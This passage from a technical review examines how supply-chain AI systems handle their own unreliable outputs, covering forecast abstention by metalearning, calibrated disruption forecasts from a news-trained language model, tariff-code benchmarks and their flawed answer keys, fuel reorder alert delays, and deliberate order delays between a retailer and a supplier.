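Besides predicting arrivals, the distributor must forecast how many parts customers will order, watch for disruptions, give each import a customs code and notice when a warehouse runs low. Researchers have built systems for all of these jobs, but only one of the studies described here set out to measure what a system gains by withholding its least reliable answers.

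### Predicting which forecasts will be poor

Inácio and colleagues train a second model to predict how badly a forecasting model will do, a method they call metalearning. The second model uses a description of the recent past, such as the trend and seasonality of the last 12 months, and not the forecast itself, so it can reject a case before the forecasting model has run.

The second model learns to predict a rank. For each past forecast of series $i$ at time $t$, the target is

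$$u_{i,t} = \frac{\text{other forecasts for series } i \text{ with a smaller error}}{\text{all forecasts for series } i + 1}$$

If a part has 19 past forecasts and 15 of them had smaller errors than this one, the target is 15/20, or 0.75. Because ranks have no units, the model can be trained on one collection of series and used on another.

The experiments used almost 3,800 monthly and quarterly series from three standard forecasting collections, M1, M3 and Tourism, none of which is a supply-chain collection. Inácio and colleagues trained the second model on one collection, adjusted it with earlier data from another, and tested it on that collection's most recent data. The table shows the average error of the forecasts the second model let through, for one of the two forecasting networks they tried. Errors are given as sMAPE, which is relative to the size of the series, and lower is better.

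| Target coverage | Tourism, monthly | Tourism, quarterly | M1, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.143 |
| 95% | 0.278 | 0.239 | 0.124 |
| 90% | 0.267 | 0.229 | 0.115 |
| 80% | 0.249 | 0.210 | 0.061 |
| 70% | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 0.215 | 0.180 | 0.042 |
| 60%, perfect ranking | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.033 |

At 80% coverage, the error fell by 14% on the monthly tourism series, 23% on the quarterly tourism series and 57% on M1. The M1 figure is the least certain, because that collection has only 203 quarterly series and a few very bad forecasts can change its average a lot. The thresholds came from earlier data, so actual coverage may differ somewhat from the target.

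The width of the prediction interval did badly as a confidence score. On the monthly tourism series, rejecting the 40% of forecasts with the widest intervals raised the error from 0.288 to 0.325. A score based on how much the size of recent errors varied, which needs less computation, lowered the error to 0.228 at 60% coverage on the same series. On the M1 series, it slightly beat the second model at 90% coverage. A firm that keeps a record of its forecast errors could start with that score.

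Because the second model ranks errors within each series, a perfect version would withhold about the same share of forecasts for every part, however accurate that part's forecasts are overall. Suppose forecasts for a filter are usually 3% off and occasionally 8%, while forecasts for a pump are usually 40% off. The model would withhold the filter's 8% errors and let through the pump's usual 40% errors. To avoid expensive mistakes, a distributor would need a model that predicts the size of the error, preferably in money.

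### Placing an order without a forecast

When the system withholds a forecast, the planner still has to decide how much to order. The study measures errors only on the forecasts the system issues, and doesn't test what people do when it withholds one. If the system withheld exactly a fifth of the monthly tourism forecasts, the table implies an average error of about 0.44 for those. Withholding them helps only if whatever the planner uses instead has a smaller error.

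Last year's average is one possible substitute for a withheld forecast. Loutis and Aïmeur (2026), in *Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience*, compared it with more elaborate methods on US weekly demand for gasoline, distillate and jet fuel. They used data from 2021 to 2023 to choose the best method for each fuel and data from 2024 to 2026 to test it. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant improvement over last year's average for any fuel. However, national fuel demand is much smoother than one firm's orders for a single pump, so the distributor should test its substitute on the cases where its system would withhold a forecast.

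A range of plausible demand may be enough for a planner to choose an order size. Suppose the pump sold about 20 units a month for a year and then 45 last month, and the system withholds its forecast. If the planner knows that next month's demand will be between 20 and 50 units, that storing an unsold pump costs \$5 a month, and that each unit short costs \$200, ordering 50 is the better choice. It wastes at most \$150, while ordering 20 could cost \$6,000. The planner also needs to know when the order closes and what the system will order if nobody decides. The method of Inácio and colleagues outputs only a predicted rank, so it provides none of this information.

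### Disruption forecasts trained on what happened next

In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a language model to forecast supply chain disruptions from the news. All three work at Lightning Rod Labs, which built the model. The outcome it forecasts is a monthly disruption index that economists calculate from detailed trade records for individual countries and products.

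A shock is a one-month rise in the index of at least one standard deviation of that country's or product's past monthly changes. For furniture, the index stood at 0.53 in October 2025 and the standard deviation was 0.35, so a value of 0.88 or more in November would count as a shock. If changes followed a normal curve centred on zero, about 16% of months would have a shock. In the training data, 14.9% did.

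For each question, the model reads recent news and the last two index values, then gives a probability $p$ of a shock next month. In training, its reward is $\log p$ if the shock happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. A 30% forecast gets −1.20 after a shock and −0.36 otherwise, while a 1% forecast gets −4.61 after a shock. The model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

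The test covered 25 countries and 88 products over four months, with 452 questions and about 47 shocks. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a shock counts as 1 and no shock as 0. Lower is better for both this score and calibration error. The last column gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Shocks among the 46 highest forecasts |
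|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 5.3 points | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 13.0 points | 4 |
| Same model before training | 0.143 | 17.4 points | 6 |
| Always 14.9% | 0.095 | 4.5 points | – |

Training cut the model's calibration error by about 70%. The trained model was also the only language model to beat the constant forecast on the Brier score, by 17%. GPT-5's highest forecasts were no better than chance, since 46 questions picked at random would have included about five shocks.

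The paper doesn't report the constant forecast's calibration error, but it works out to 4.5 percentage points, since the forecast was always 14.9% and shocks occurred 10.4% of the time. The constant forecast is therefore slightly better calibrated than the trained model, but unlike that model it can't rank the risks. Four months is a short test, and the 452 questions are far from independent because one trade dispute can affect dozens of products at once.

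Turtel and colleagues did not test abstention, since their model answered every question. Their closest result is the count of shocks among the highest tenth of forecasts, which shows what would happen if a firm had time to act on only 46 warnings. The firm would catch 16 shocks, miss about 31 and respond to 30 false alarms. But the model's low forecasts are still predictions that no shock will happen, so the missed shocks would be wrong commitments if the firm relied on those forecasts.

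### What calibrated probabilities would allow

With calibrated probabilities, a firm could use costs to decide when to buy extra stock, when to do nothing and when to call its suppliers first. It would also have to work out how the index relates to delays in its own deliveries. Suppose the distributor's containers are late 40% of the time in months with a shock and 10% of the time in other months. A 10% chance of a shock then means a 13% chance of a late container, and a 30% chance of a shock means a 19% chance. Only the 19% chance is above the one-in-six (about 17%) threshold for booking a flight without a review.

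The trained model isn't yet accurate enough for the lower edge of the distributor's review band, a 5% chance of delay, because its average calibration error is about as large as that threshold. If shocks had costs in the same proportions as delays, the firm couldn't be sure whether to ignore or investigate a forecast of 5%.

A live system would also need October's index value in time to forecast November, but Turtel and colleagues note that conventional indicators arrive late and are then revised.

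### Tariff codes and the answer key

Every import needs a code from the Harmonized System, the international list of goods that customs authorities use to set duties. The first six digits are the same everywhere, and countries add their own after that.

*HSCODECOMP* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems assign ten-digit customs codes to 632 products from an online marketplace. The best, an agent running on GPT-5, got the two-digit chapter right for 82% of products, the first six digits for 62% and all ten digits for 46.8%. Human experts got all ten digits right for 95.0%. Missing details caused some of the errors. Adding the product photograph, which can show a material that the description leaves out, raised this agent's ten-digit accuracy from 42.7% to 46.8%, but made almost no difference with some other models.

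To make the answer key, two experts coded each product separately. If they disagreed, a senior expert chose between their codes, and the researchers dropped the product if neither was valid. Another expert then rechecked a random tenth of the products and disagreed with the key on 2%, or about one product in 63. This low rate doesn't show that tariff classification is nearly unambiguous, because the recheck took place after the senior expert had settled the earlier disagreements and the researchers had removed some difficult products.

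A later audit found far more doubt. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works through the tariff rules in fixed steps. Its first choice matched the six-digit code in the answer key for 406 products and differed for 226. For each mismatch, a separate language model compared the two codes with the official rules, and a human expert with customs training then confirmed or changed the model's verdict.

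| Verdict | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules favour the system's code | 96 | The key puts a self-adhesive screen film under "other articles of plastics", although such films have their own heading |
| Rules favour the key | 34 | The system coded 3D-printer filament by its material when the rules put its form first |
| Professional classifiers could differ | 83 | A video cable fits two codes, and practice varies by country |
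| Faulty description or label | 13 | The key uses a code for knitted trousers for a pair of denim jeans, which are woven |

### What the audit does to measured error

Measured against the original key, the system is wrong on 35.8% of products. If the products where the rules favour its code and those with faulty data no longer count as errors, the rate falls to 18.5%. If the 83 disputed products don't count either, it falls to 5.4%. (Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 85.8% and 96.2% for these two cases, but their own counts give 81.5% and 94.6%.)

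These lower figures are too favourable, because the audit covered only the disagreements, and such an audit can raise a system's score but never lower it. The system and the key may both be wrong on some of the 406 products where they agree, and some of those products may be disputed too. The people who built the system also ran the audit, and they call its results preliminary. But even if they misjudged half of the 96 products, the key would contain many more doubtful codes than the 2% recheck suggests.

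An answer key with only one code per product can't test abstention properly. When the system withholds its answer on the video cable, the abstention counts as an avoided error if the system's best guess differed from the key, and as a false abstention if it matched. The cable is equally ambiguous in both cases. A fair test would list every defensible code or mark the product as disputed.

The audit also affects what the system should do when it abstains. Sending a disputed product to another classifier may only add another opinion, whereas a ruling from the customs authority would settle which code applies. A ruling is worth requesting only if the codes carry different duties or import restrictions, since otherwise the distributor can use either. If a reviewer has the same habits as the experts who made the key, sending that reviewer the 96 products where the rules favour the system would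 make the results worse.

The system does abstain in one limited way, by stopping at six digits and flagging the ambiguity when a description doesn't settle the national digits. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often these flags are right, but their error analysis suggests how far a confidence score could help. On 158 products, the system's first four digits differed from the key. In 104 of these cases, the key's heading was still on the system's shortlist, so a small margin between candidates might have shown that the answer was uncertain. In the other 54, the system had already discarded that heading, so comparing the remaining candidates could not have recovered it.

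### An alert that waits until morning

Deciding when a fuel depot should reorder is a simpler problem. Loutis and Aïmeur built software that raises an alert when a depot's stock, including fuel on order, falls below a set level. They then simulated how long each replenishment would take and split the time into four parts: the delay before someone who can act learns of the shortage (information delay), the time to prepare, approve and send the order (decision delay), the wait for a loading slot, and the trip to the depot.

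| Arrangement | Information | Decision | Dispatch | Transit | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reports | 24.0 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 73.7 |
| Outgoing deliveries entered at 8 p.m. | 7.8 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 32.1 | 55.3 |
| Entered at 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. | 4.1 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 31.2 | 46.5 |
| Hourly meter readings (not built) | 0.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 32.7 | 44.3 |

Entering deliveries in the evening cut the information delay by about 16 hours but added about seven to the decision delay, because the alert goes out immediately and nobody responds until the next working morning. Adding an 11 a.m. entry helps because some alerts then arrive while people are at work. Transit time makes up 45% of the manual total and software can't shorten it, so even instant information, decisions and dispatch would cut that total by only about 55%.

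The distributor would have the same problem if its system noticed conflicting port reports at 8 p.m. on Tuesday and referred the container to a planner who wouldn't arrive until Wednesday. Detecting the conflict faster that evening would not get it reviewed any sooner. The distributor could run the check at noon, keep a planner on call, or let the system apply a cost-based fallback to flights that leave before the office opens.

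All these delays were simulated, and the manual procedure used as the baseline was invented. With two entries a day, the saving was 36.9% in the main simulation and between 30.6% and 40.3% under most of the alternative assumptions. It rose to 75.8% if the manual morning report arrived too late for the daily review. A saving is plausible, but a firm with different working hours may not see the same figures.

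The software tests produced measurements, though on synthetic records. The system raised all 244 expected alerts under a normal load and all 1,144 under five times that load, with no false alarms. Alerts triggered by a new record took less than 0.7 seconds. The expected alerts came from stock limits and similar rules. The test therefore shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not whether those rules give useful warning of a shortage.

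The same software includes a form of abstention that Loutis and Aïmeur did measure. It quarantines suspicious incoming records for someone to correct instead of adding them to the stock figures. In three tests with errors planted in 5% of records, it let no faulty records through and held back between 0.4% and 0.6% of the valid ones. In a separate test, it stopped 24 of 30 planted errors. Because it checks for conflicting evidence, it missed all four errors that were consistent with every other record, as a plausible typing error can be.

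### Waiting that helps the supplier

Waiting normally benefits the firm that waits, because it learns more before it chooses. *Designing Information Delays in Supply Chains* (Talwai, Caldentey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the benefit goes to someone else. A retailer orders from a supplier that can't see the retailer's sales, so the supplier has to forecast the next order from past orders.

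Customer demand varies at random around a fixed average, independently from one period to the next. If the retailer orders exactly what it has just sold, the supplier can't predict any of the variation in the next order. If it orders half of that amount now and half in the next period, the supplier can predict half of the next order's variation. The table sets the variation in one period's demand to 1.

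| Retailer's rule | Variance of retailer's inventory | Supplier's forecast error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Order all of it now | 1 | 1 |
| Order all of it one period late | 2 | 1 |
| Order half now, half one period late | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Delaying the whole order only does harm, because the supplier sees the same unpredictable sequence one period later. Splitting the order halves the supplier's forecast error but makes the retailer's inventory more volatile. In this model, each firm's costs are proportional to the standard deviation, so splitting halves the supplier's costs and raises the retailer's by 12%. The retailer has no reason to agree unless the supplier shares the saving, for instance with a discount.

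The best split depends on the ratio $\kappa$ between what a unit of variability costs the retailer and what it costs the supplier. When $\kappa$ is at least $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, the retailer should postpone a share of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 - 1}}$$

of each order by one period. The share is 50% at that minimum, 35% when $\kappa$ is 3, and 10% when it is 10. When the supplier's costs matter more than this, the best rule spreads each order over many periods. A simple approximation still comes within 1.2% of the lowest joint cost when $\kappa$ is 1. Talwai and colleagues also show that a more complicated rule can backfire if the supplier looks only at recent orders.

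Sending the supplier the sales figures would work better than hiding a signal in the orders. If the retailer then placed each order one period late, the supplier would know the next order exactly, so even the pure delay would become useful. The model also assumes that customers wait when stock runs out. A distributor whose customers buy elsewhere would lose more from volatile inventory than the model's figures suggest.

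### Live operation, replay and simulation

None of these six studies reports results from a live supply chain.

| Study | Source of the results | Test of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Inácio and colleagues | Replay of past series | Error on the forecasts issued |
| Turtel and colleagues | Replay of four months of real outcomes | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Real product listings with an expert key | None |
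| Zhang and colleagues | The same listings, plus an audit | Ambiguity flags, but no measure of their accuracy |
| Loutis and Aïmeur | Software tests on synthetic records, simulated delays | Quarantine of suspicious records |
| Talwai and colleagues | Mathematical model | None |

The tariff system may be closest to everyday use, since Zhang and colleagues mention several production releases, but the accuracy they report comes from the benchmark. The replenishment experiments and the inventory game described earlier were simulations, although the replenishment study also replayed one firm's cash-management records. Companies may run abstaining systems without publishing the results.

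The forecasting result is the easiest to check elsewhere, because a firm can replay its own sales history and compare the errors of accepted and withheld forecasts without involving its planners. The fuel study's decision delay is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depends on when people work and how quickly they answer an alert. No operator took part in that study.
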